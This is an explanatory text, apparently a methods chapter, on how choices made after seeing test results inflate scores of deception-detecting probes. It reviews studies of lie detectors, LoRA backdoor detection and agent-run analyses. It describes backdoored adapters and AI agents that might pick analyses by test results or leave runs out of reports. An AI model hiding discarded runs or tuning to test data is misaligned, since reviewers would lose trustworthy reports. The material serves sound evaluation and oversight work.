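The builders can calculate intervals that hold for all 48 settings together. They resample the test prompts many times and record the largest deviation among the settings in each resample, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these deviations replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96. For 48 independent errors it is about 3.3, which gives an interval of 0.80 to 0.92 for layer 20 at rank 16. The same method gives an interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.11 for that setting's lead over the frozen one, if the correlation between the two settings' errors is 0.64. The builders can therefore say that this setting works well, but they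 can't say it works better than the frozen one, because the interval for its lead includes zero.

The other 47 scores all come from the same 400 answers, so they share much of their sampling error and don't count as 47 independent replications.

### What the builders may write

| Sentence | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The frozen detector had an AUROC of 0.81 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.85)." | Yes | This is the planned test. |
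| "Across all 48 settings, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.86." | Yes | It includes the weak settings. |
| "In a sweep after the test, layer 20 at rank 16 scored 0.86, the highest of 48 settings." | Yes | It explains how the builders found the score. |
| "Our detector achieves an AUROC of up to 0.86." | No | The test answers chose that setting. |
| "Layer 20 is the best layer for detecting deception." | No | Its lead over layer 16 could be chance. |
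| "The result holds whatever the setting." | No | Every setting at rank 1 did much worse. |
| "Another 47 analyses confirm the result." | No | They use the same answers. |

The same limits apply to comparisons between detectors. If another detector with its own frozen setting scored 0.83 on these answers, the builders could not use the 0.86 to claim that theirs is better.

Publishing only the part of the table around the frozen setting would also be misleading. The builders had already seen the results when they defined the group of 12 settings with scores from 0.77 to 0.86, however natural that group looks. They can describe it as long as they also give the other 36 scores.

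### If the frozen setting is on a narrow peak

Suppose layers 12 and 20 had scored only 0.66 and 0.68 at rank 4, while layer 16 still scored 0.81. The primary result would remain 0.81, because the frozen detector and its test would not have changed. But neighbouring layers usually have similar activations, so the builders would need to look for an explanation. Random variation among test answers would be an unlikely cause, because even the smaller gap, 0.13, is about seven standard errors at a correlation of 0.64.

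The code might read the wrong tokens at the other layers, or something at layer 16 might reveal the label, as the answer letter did in Ben-Ami and colleagues' late layers. Or the model may really represent deception at layer 16 and transform it soon afterwards. Until the builders know which explanation is right, they should limit their claim to that layer of that version of the model. A small update could move the peak.

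A different selection rule for a later detector, such as averaging each layer's validation score with those of its two neighbours, could avoid narrow peaks. That rule would still have selected layer 16 in the invented validation results.

### If another setting looks better

If the builders want to use layer 20 at rank 16, they have to begin a new version of the study.

1. Report 0.81 as the primary result and 0.86 as a result of the sweep.
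2. Treat the old test answers as validation data from now on.
3. Compare the old and new settings on fresh validation answers.
4. If the new setting wins, use it to score the calibration answers and set a new threshold.
5. Freeze version 2.0 and test it once on fresh test answers, with version 1.0 as a comparison.

The builders can reuse the calibration answers because those answers did not influence the choice of layer. They need fresh validation answers because layer 20's advantage was found on the old test answers, so it would probably score higher on them again even if it were no better in general.

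This may not be worth the effort. If the true lead is 0.02 and the correlation is 0.64, the builders would need about 1,400 honest and 1,400 deceptive test answers for an 80% chance of detecting the lead. They could reasonably keep version 1.0, which has already met its success criterion, and collect examples of new kinds of deception instead.

### Checking a locked choice

After freezing a setting, researchers can check how stable their choice was. Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learned but Not Read* for models that predict where people look in an image. For each glance, the model produces a map of probabilities, and a "readout" turns the map into a single point. The researchers compared 14 readouts on a development set by their average rank on three measures. Three tied for first, so the researchers applied the tie-break rule and locked a readout that moderately sharpens the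 map before averaging it.

They then tried other degrees of sharpening on the same development set. ScanMatch, one of the measures, stayed between 0.471 and 0.482 across four nearby values and fell to 0.416 at a distant one. The locked value scored 0.478. A sharper readout did slightly better, but they did not switch to it.

They also reran the selection. The original selection used three training runs with different random seeds, so they left out one run at a time and applied the rule to the other two. Two of the three reruns gave the same readout, and the third gave an average of the five most probable points. The development data evidently could not separate the leading candidates. Those candidates scored almost the same, so the choice between them matters little for performance, but this result would undermine a claim that the chosen readout is the best.

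Guo and colleagues drew up the candidate list after seeing comparisons on one of their test sets, so they label their results on that set exploratory. Their stronger evidence comes from two other collections that did not influence the choice. On both, the locked readout raised ScanMatch by 0.045, with 95% intervals well above zero.

The locked sharpening did not suit a model that chooses each point using the previous ones. For that model, taking the most probable point worked best on the development data, and all six measures got worse when the researchers applied the sharpening anyway. A plateau around a setting in one model is therefore weak evidence that the setting will suit another.

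### When a sweep changes the question

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) studied whether irrelevant details affect a language model's confidence in physics answers. They wrote families of four problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. A family counts as affected if the log-probability of the correct answer falls by at least 0.5 in one of the other versions, which means the probability falls by a factor of at least about 1.65. A probe then predicts from the model's activations which families are affected.

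The researchers registered the cut-off of 0.5 before training any probe. When they later swept cut-offs from 0.1 to 2.0, the probe's AUROC was 0.731 at 0.5 and highest at 1.5, where it was 0.782. They kept 0.5 as the main definition and noted that it was not the most favourable cut-off.

This was the right decision, partly because they had registered the cut-off. The cut-off also defines the target, as in Nghiem and colleagues' study, so the two AUROCs measure success at different tasks. The higher one may only mean that large drops are easier to predict. The sweep does support the claim that the probe works under a range of definitions of the target, since its lowest AUROC was 0.722.

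The layer was chosen less strictly. The main AUROC of 0.760, which comes from a separate run from the sweep, is the highest across 28 layers, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals do not account for this selection. With 70 affected and 65 unaffected families, the standard error is about 0.04. If the layers were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.9, choosing the best would add about 0.026 to the AUROC. That is most of the probe's 0.033 lead over a simpler predictor based on the model's uncertainty about its next word. The researchers already describe that lead as statistically indistinguishable from zero.

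A sweep over definitions is most useful when it shows where a conclusion stops holding. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examines detectors of unusual graphs and calls a detector "blind" to a type of anomaly if its score is below 60. One of the paper's conclusions requires three conditions, including a minimum share of blind cases. In a sweep that the paper labels "post hoc and descriptive", all three conditions hold at cut-offs from 57.5 to 70, but not at 55 or below. The conclusion therefore holds at every cut-off above 60 in the sweep, but only at those slightly below it.

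#### A default taken from the sweep

In other studies, the sweep determines the main setting. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for tampered LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weight changes that people share to adapt a language model to a task. A tampered adapter can contain a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. The detector looks for unusual patterns in the weights without running the model.

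The researchers scored each combination of layer and rank by averaging four measures of how well it separates clean adapters from tampered ones. They first rescaled each measure so that the worst combination in the sweep got 0 and the best got 1. The average therefore shows how a combination compares with the others in the sweep, not how accurately it detects tampering.

| Layer | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
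|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | | 0.27 | |
| 9 | | 0.07 | |
| 21 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 27 | | 0.74 | |

The paper uses layer 21 and rank 16 as its default setting. Its description of the sweep does not say which adapters were used. If any came from the held-out test, the test data helped to choose the setting for the main results, including 97% accuracy on 100 Llama adapters.

In either case, the choice narrows the claim, because the layer and rank here are properties of the adapters, not of the detector. All the adapters in the Llama benchmark have rank 16 and change layer 21. The researchers say they avoided higher ranks because a backdoor then blends into the noise of ordinary training. But an attacker can use a higher rank. To show that the detector can screen a public collection, the researchers would need to test it on adapters with many ranks and layers, including those where it does badly.

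### Choosing the main setting after the sweep

Some researchers choose their main setting after a sweep and disclose that they did so. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can identify where its activations have been altered. The model reads nine numbered sentences while the researchers add a vector to its activations for one of them, and it then has to identify that sentence. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

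The researchers swept over layers and strengths, then focused on a strong alteration at layer 0. A 32-billion-parameter model named the right sentence 89.6% of the time with this alteration, compared with 37.7% for an equally strong one at layer 6. They state in a figure caption and among the limitations that they chose the main setting after inspecting the sweep.

A gap of 52 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to luck, and the same layer and strength performed best in each of three checks that held out one random seed. The disclosure still matters because readers now know that 89.6% is the model's performance under favourable conditions, and that it would be wrong to quote it as a general measure of the model's ability.

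Rubin and colleagues chose the layer and strength at which the finished model answered best, which could also affect the study's comparison of training stages. Early in training, a probe could identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than guessing. A partly trained model might have answered better at a different layer or strength, so the choice could explain part of the delay between the probe's success and the model's.

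In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) studied what medical models learn from raw data beyond the features that experts use. Their method removes the parts of a model's internal representation whose correlation with the expert features reaches a threshold, then tests whether the remainder helps prediction. They used a threshold of 0.40 for artificial images, skin lesions and antidepressant records, and did not choose this main setting by taking the highest score in a sweep.

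One study of X-ray images of the heart's arteries trained a separate model at each of several thresholds. The AUROC was about 0.79 at thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.835 at 0.7. The study then examined what each model relied on, rather than presenting 0.7 as the best threshold. At 0.5, blanking out the expert's outline of the vessels lowered the AUROC by 0.261, while blanking out the image had almost no effect. At 0.7, the pattern was reversed. Each threshold had only one training run, so the difference could be due to the random starting point.

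They also suggest choosing the lowest threshold at which the model predicts as well as one trained on the raw data alone. Anyone who follows this advice should compare the models on validation data to avoid selecting the threshold on the test set.

A fixed threshold also leaves other choices open, such as which random seeds to report. For the artificial images, Tello Ayala and colleagues committed to seeds 909 to 913 before generating the test data, but their main results use seeds 907 to 911. They added 907 and 908 after seeing test results, and 912 and 913 are missing. They disclose the change and do not present the five runs as a planned replication.

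### The case for reporting every setting

Some methodologists argue that a study doesn't need one primary setting. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list every reasonable option for each choice in a study, run all the combinations and report all the results. Psychologists developed the method after finding that many published effects depended on arbitrary choices. In one contested study of women's political preferences, the result depended heavily on who counted as "single".

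*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) argues that machine learning has the same problem. If researchers optimise too early, they learn which setting performed best but not how the result depends on their choices. The paper illustrates this with a dispute over two methods of training neural networks, SGD and Adam. Earlier work had found that networks trained with SGD were better at recognising images, but two replications eliminated this advantage by tuning a minor setting of Adam called epsilon.

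Bell and colleagues tried 96 combinations of epsilon and the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. SGD did better than Adam over a wide middle range of learning rates, while Adam did better at low rates and perhaps at very high ones. Epsilon made almost no difference. Two studies that each fixed a single learning rate could therefore have reached clear but opposite conclusions.

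They measured every combination on test data. This is less of a problem than it would be for the invented detector, because their conclusion is about the pattern across all combinations, which no single lucky score can create. However, they did not test whether the whole pattern could be due to chance.

#### Testing all the settings together

Specification-curve analysis, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson described in a 2020 paper, adds such a test. It would work as follows for the invented detector.

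1. List the reasonable settings before seeing any results.
2. Calculate the AUROC of each one and plot them from lowest to highest. This plot is the specification curve.
3. Summarise the curve with one number, such as the median.
4. Shuffle the "honest" and "deceptive" labels among the test answers, so that any remaining connection with the scores is accidental, and calculate the median again.
5. Repeat step 4 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffled medians that are at least as high as the real one.

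Each shuffle applies to all 48 settings at once, so it preserves the correlations between them. Because there is only one test, researchers don't need to correct for 48 comparisons. Other summaries include the share of settings with a statistically significant result in the expected direction. When shuffling would destroy other relationships in the data, researchers can instead remove the estimated effect and then resample.

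The median of the 48 test scores is 0.70. The shuffled medians would centre on 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.03 or less, so the real median would be far outside their range. This would show only that the scores have some connection with deception. Comparing each setting with a classifier that uses only the text would be more useful. The builders could resample the prompts, recalculate all 48 differences in score each time and report an interval for the median difference.

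The weakness of both methods is that their results depend on which settings the researcher lists as reasonable. Over all 48 settings the median is 0.70, but over the 12 whole-answer settings at layer 12 or later with rank 4 or 16 it is about 0.82. A researcher who chooses the list after seeing the scores can report either figure, so the list needs to be fixed beforehand, just as a single setting does. Adding poor settings to the list can also make a good detector look weak.

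#### When it is the better design

A multiverse or specification-curve analysis is the better design for testing a claim about a general pattern, such as the claim that a language model's middle layers contain information about deception. That claim matters even if nobody uses a particular probe, and a result from one layer would support it only weakly. These methods also suit disputes in which each side has used different but defensible settings, and cases with too little data to choose among settings reliably.

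A single frozen setting is better when someone intends to use the detector. An alarm needs one probe and one threshold, which a median of 48 AUROCs does not provide. Bell and colleagues accept that optimisation becomes appropriate as work moves from research towards deployment.

A study can also combine the two designs. Before the test, the builders could have named the layer 16 result as primary and the median over a fixed list of settings, with its own interval, as secondary. They would then have had both a tested detector and a planned answer to the broader question of whether probes of this kind can detect deception.

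## Judging whether a report has a forking-paths problem

The builders of the invented detector can prove that they fixed their setting before the test because they deposited the configuration first. Few machine-learning studies do this. A typical paper names one layer, one signature and one threshold, and may not report when or why the researchers chose them. The result can mislead even if the researchers ran a single analysis in good faith, rather than trying many settings and hiding the failures.

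### How one analysis can mislead

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that this calculation assumes the researchers would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like. If different data would have led the researchers to a different analysis, chance had more ways to produce a success than the p-value accounts for.

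Gelman and Loken discuss a study by Beall and Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The study combined the two colours, but a difference in only one would also have fitted the theory. It compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, and reported opposite effects for single and married women instead of one effect for all women. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test a specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that many statistical tests could have supported that hypothesis.

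The same thing can happen with detectors. Suppose 1,000 teams each test a detector with a true AUROC of 0.75, and count it as a success if the 95% interval lies entirely above 0.75. About 25 teams will succeed by luck. Now suppose every team that fails switches from the whole-answer average to the last token, which is no better, and tests again. If the errors of the two signatures are independent, about 24 more teams will succeed, raising the rate of false successes from 2.5% to 4.9%. The first 25 teams ran only one analysis each, and may never have thought about the last token. But they would have switched if they had failed, so the 4.9% rate applies to them too.

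A p-value is a statement about data that never occurred, so anyone who relies on one has to consider what they would have done with other data. Gelman and Loken use this argument to defend criticising researchers for something they didn't do, which may seem unfair and which they accept is paradoxical.

Researchers could answer that they would have run the same analysis whatever the data had looked like. Gelman and Loken find this implausible, partly because researchers with a fixed plan could have registered it. The lack of registration is weak evidence, since a team can have a plan without thinking to register it. Their comparison of the two fertility studies is more convincing, because it shows that the field had no single standard analysis.

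Researchers could also answer that an analysis should depend on the data, because a paper should report what they found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this view, but accepting it means giving up the usual interpretation of the p-value. They also say the problem is small when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise.

### Deliberate searching and open comparison

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated what happens when researchers try several analyses and report one that worked. The simulated experiments had no real effect and 20 people in each of two groups, so a single planned test would give a false positive 5% of the time.

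| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Use either of two outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender in several ways, or not at all | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and choose which to compare | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

"False-Positive Psychology" describes a real experiment that appeared to show that listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The short version of the experiment's report mentions 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for the father's age. The full version lists 34 students, three songs, a dozen questions and a check of the results after every ten or so participants. Without the adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

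Simmons and colleagues don't think most such searching is dishonest. Researchers face ambiguous decisions and want a positive result, so they easily persuade themselves that the analysis that worked was the right one. Simmons and colleagues propose that authors disclose every measure and condition, and give the results with and without any excluded cases.

Disclosure works less well for the problem Gelman and Loken describe, because a team that ran only one analysis has no other results to disclose. The table compares four ways of using the test data.

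| What the researchers do | Settings run on the test set | Settings reported | Does the reported score tend to be too high? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one setting before the test | 1 | 1 | No |
| Use one setting, but would have switched after a weak result | Often 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Try many settings and report the best | Many | 1 | Yes |
| Try many settings and report them all | Many | All | No, unless someone picks out the best |

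The last row describes an honest sweep or a multiverse analysis. Running many settings on the test set is therefore not a fault in itself.

### A test for each choice

For each choice in a report, a reader can ask whether the researchers would have chosen differently if the test results had been different. If so, the choice could have raised the reported score.

A report has a forking-paths problem only if choices in the analysis depended on the test results. Choosing layer 16 for the hypothetical detector by its validation score doesn't bias the test result of 0.81. The psychology studies had no held-out data, so any choice that depended on the data was a problem.

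The same kind of choice can be harmless or serious, depending on what the researchers had seen when they made it.

| Choice | No risk | Some risk | Serious risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Taken from earlier work on other data | Taken from earlier work that used the same test set | Changed after a weak test result |
| Signature | Redefined after reading errors on validation answers | Redefined after reading test answers, but not their scores | Redefined after reading the detector's errors on the test |
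| Threshold | Set on calibration answers before the test | Set on calibration answers by a team that had seen test scores | Moved to improve the alarm rates on the test |
| Data set | Dropped before scoring because the file was damaged | Dropped after scoring for a fault that the team then looked for in every data set | Dropped because the detector did badly on it |
| Metric | Named before the test | Swapped after the test, with both results reported | Swapped after the test, with only the new result reported |

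Redefining the signature can look like ordinary debugging. The invented detector caught 54 of the 200 deceptive test answers. Suppose its builders read the answers it missed, notice that 12 of them end with an apology, and leave the last sentence out of the average. If the detector then catches all 12, its true-positive rate rises from 27% to 33%. The change may be a good idea, but the builders chose it after reading those 12 answers, so catching them isn't evidence that it works on new ones.

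Dropping a data set can have a larger effect. A detector with AUROCs of 0.84, 0.83, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.62 on five data sets averages 0.78, or 0.82 without the last one. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, warn that machine-learning researchers can choose their data set or metric after seeing the results, and then write as if they had planned that choice.

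A choice can affect only some of a report's figures. For example, moving the threshold changes the alarm rates but not the AUROC, so a reader who doubts how the threshold was chosen could still trust the AUROC.

Readers can't observe what a team would have done with other results, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. The best evidence is a dated plan. Readers can also check whether the team made the same choice in its earlier papers, and whether the reason it gives was available before the test. A general reason such as "middle layers usually work best" was available by then, but "this layer separated the classes more clearly" may be based on the test results.

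Finally, a risky choice may have done little harm if the reported effect is much larger than SE × √(2 ln K), the ceiling on the inflation expected from picking the best of K options by chance.

### A disclosed exception in a lie-detector study

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a study from September 2026, changed their layer rule for two of the probes they tested and said so. They asked whether lie detectors still recognise falsehoods when a language model plays a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They compared a new probe with older ones on 1,486 questions, each with a true answer and a false one.

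In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In the second, both answers followed the character's prompt. Three further tests contrasted truth with something a probe might detect instead: how likely the answer was, what the character believed, and whether the answer obeyed a formatting instruction.

Von Klinski and colleagues' rule was to take the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on validation data held out from each probe's own training set. For two probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, this gave layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B, counting from zero. The instruction probe is trained on statements that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The self-description probe is built from the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question of whether the model is being deceptive. For these two probes, von Klinski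 and colleagues instead used the layers that did best on a separate set of role-playing dialogues, 22 and 36, and reported the early layers as controls.

| Test (AUROC) | Instruction probe, layer 4 | Instruction probe, layer 22 | Self-description probe, layer 5 | Self-description probe, layer 36 | New probe, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 | 0.980 |
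| Same character prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 | 0.976 |
| Truth against likelihood | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 | 1.000 |
| Truth against the character's belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Truth against obedience | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 | 1.000 |

#### Whom the exception favoured

The exception raised five of the ten scores for the two older probes and lowered the other five, but the paper describes it as an advantage for these probes, which the new probe is compared with.

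Some of the lower scores support the paper's argument that older probes measure things other than truth. At layer 22, the instruction probe scored 0.170 when truth conflicted with obedience, so it usually ranked the obedient falsehood as more truthful. At layer 4 it scored 0.520, which is close to guessing and would not have supported that argument. The exception was meant to help the older probes, but it also gave the paper a clearer example.

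von Klinski and colleagues add that their exception is consistent with how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues originally chose the layers. They cite the original study but don't describe its procedure, so this point rests on their word, and a reviewer should compare the two methods.

#### Whether the test results influenced it

The main text justifies the exception by noting that middle layers usually work best, a reason available before the test. The appendix says the early layers separated true from false answers poorly in most evaluations and "therefore" appear as controls. That reason depends on test results. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers had seen those results when they made the exception, so it belongs in the "some risk" column.

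The main conclusion doesn't depend on it. When both answers followed the character's prompt, neither older probe scored above 0.655 at either layer, while the new one scored 0.976. The claim that older probes confuse truth with obedience also still holds, because the other seven in the comparison scored between 0.032 and 0.393 on that test.

One of the paper's examples does depend on the exception. The paper lists the instruction probe among those that did well with the original prompts and then fell below chance, in this case from 0.862 to 0.438. At layer 4, the probe was already weak with the original prompts. The general point still holds, because another older probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 with its layer chosen by the normal rule. Readers can't repeat this check for the paper's two Gemma models because it reports the early-layer controls only for Llama.

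#### The design of the new probe

The new probe raises a larger question than the exception, because von Klinski and colleagues designed it after seeing how the older probes failed on these tests. They added training questions in which the prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer, so that the probe could not use obedience or likelihood as a shortcut. This resembles redefining a signature after seeing the test errors.

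The new probe's lead is unlikely to be luck. It beat the best older probe by 0.075 on the second test. With almost 1,500 answers of each kind, the standard error is only about 0.004 if the answers are independent. Choosing the best of ten equally good designs could add no more than about 0.01 to the lead.

But the researchers built the probe to resist the same confusions that these tests measure. Its perfect scores show that the training data removed those confusions, but not how the probe would handle others. The researchers say that the perfect scores are unsurprising and that more such confusions probably exist.

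The researchers could have avoided the doubt about the layers by adding one line to their rule. For example, they could have committed to choosing again, using the role-playing dialogues, if the chosen layer was in the first tenth of the model.

### When AI agents run the analyses

AI agents can now write and run a whole analysis, so trying another path takes much less work. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists the choices researchers are free to make when the subjects of an experiment are AI agents, including the model, the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the output, the number of retries, the treatment of refusals, the statistical analysis and what to report.

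To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number just mentioned. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question, distance and presentation of the number, and treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, depending on the combination. A researcher could even have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

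The simulation shows how much the results can vary, but not how often researchers exploit that variation. Some of the 2,430 combinations may also measure different things, in which case their results should differ.

#### Mapping hundreds of analyses

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) gives a method for finding the choices in a large collection of finished analyses. Language models read each program and its written report, extract the decisions, and group the ones that answer the same question. Two choices count as separate decisions if one competent analyst could make both in the same program, and otherwise as alternatives at the same fork.

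The researchers applied it to 204 analyses by AI agents and 19 by human teams, all of which used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The AI analyses came from an earlier study, which ran one Claude model with five sets of instructions, ranging from neutral to "maximize support" for the hypothesis.

The method found 317 forks with 777 options. Most forks were rare, and only 17 were both contested and common, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them. Of the most common decisions, 60% had no counterpart in the earlier study's list, so a reviewer using a standard list of choices could miss many of them.

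Written reports were also incomplete. On their own, they revealed about 64% of the decisions in the AI agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. By a stricter measure, 7–9% of decisions appeared in the code but nowhere in the text. The 7–9% estimate is uncertain because it roughly doubled when the researchers used a different language model to read the analyses.

The map itself also varies, because rerunning the last grouping stage on identical input gave between 281 and 317 forks. The common forks were stable, because all 40 that more than ten analyses had reached in one full run reappeared in a second. The evidence comes from a single data set and shows that separate agents make different choices, but it doesn't show that any one agent searched for a result it liked.

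#### Showing people the other paths

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people judge an analysis differently when they can see the alternatives. The 48 participants had some knowledge of statistics. Each answered two questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, before and after seeing results. For one question they saw a single analysis with an extreme result, and for the other, three or nine analyses.

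The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. People who saw several analyses moved 0.28 less, and their final beliefs were closer to the median of all the analyses. They also spent over two minutes longer on the task and found it harder. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative model or control variable.

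This suggests that telling reviewers to "consider alternatives" will do little unless someone shows them the alternatives. But the study tested readers, not agents. Human experts chose the methods for every analysis, and an AI agent then wrote the code.

It also has a small forking path, which the researchers disclose. After finding large outliers on the 0-to-1 scale, they removed values below −0.5 or above 1.5, a step that wasn't in their registered plan. They probably wouldn't have added this rule if the data had been different, so the 0.28 carries some risk of bias. The result about the median doesn't use that scale and is in the same direction, though weaker.

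### Why every run belongs in a log

When each analysis takes a week, researchers can't try many, and colleagues may remember the ones that failed. An agent can fit all 48 of the invented detector's settings in one session and write a report on the best. Vaccaro describes this combination of many possible choices and quick runs as the main danger, because the discarded runs don't appear in the paper.

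Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, draw the opposite conclusion. They doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who distrusts the result can run it again. Vaccaro replies that rerunning the published code reproduces only the published path. It doesn't show which prompts and models the researchers tried first, and busy reviewers rarely test alternatives themselves.

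Vaccaro's reply is stronger when the test set is fixed. Rerunning the invented detector's best setting on the same 400 answers would give 0.86 every time. New test answers would show how much of that score was luck, but they are hard to get even when computation is plentiful.

Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. A log that records the time, full setting, data set and score of every run makes that disclosure easier to check. The system that holds the test answers should write the log, so that neither the researchers nor their agent can leave a run out. A reviewer can then count the settings and use that number as K in the ceiling formula.

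None of these three studies measured how much hidden searching such logs would reveal, so the case for the logs rests on argument. The logs would also miss a team that reads the test answers, changes its signature and then runs one analysis, because only the analysis would be recorded. The log therefore has to record when anyone opened the test data, as well as when anyone scored it.

With an AI agent, though, researchers could check what it would have done with other results. They could give fresh copies of the agent the same task, tell half that the test AUROC was 0.81 and the other half that it was 0.72, and count how many in each group propose a new layer. If only copies told 0.72 do, the agent's choices depend on the test result, and it should not see that result until the configuration is frozen.

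### A checklist for reviewers

1. List the layer, rank, signature, threshold, metric, data sets and exclusions, and find out which data the researchers had seen when they chose each one.
2. For each choice, ask whether different test results would have led to a different one.
3. Look for a dated plan, and compare the choices with those in the team's earlier papers.
4. Count every setting that anyone ran on the test set, including in earlier projects, and compare the ceiling on luck with the claimed improvement.
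5. For each exception to a rule, ask whom it helped and what the result would have been without it.
6. If an AI agent did the work, read its code as well as its report, and ask for the log of every run and every access to the test data.
7. Where a choice carries serious risk, ask for the result under the original choice, and treat the new result as exploratory until the researchers repeat it on fresh data.
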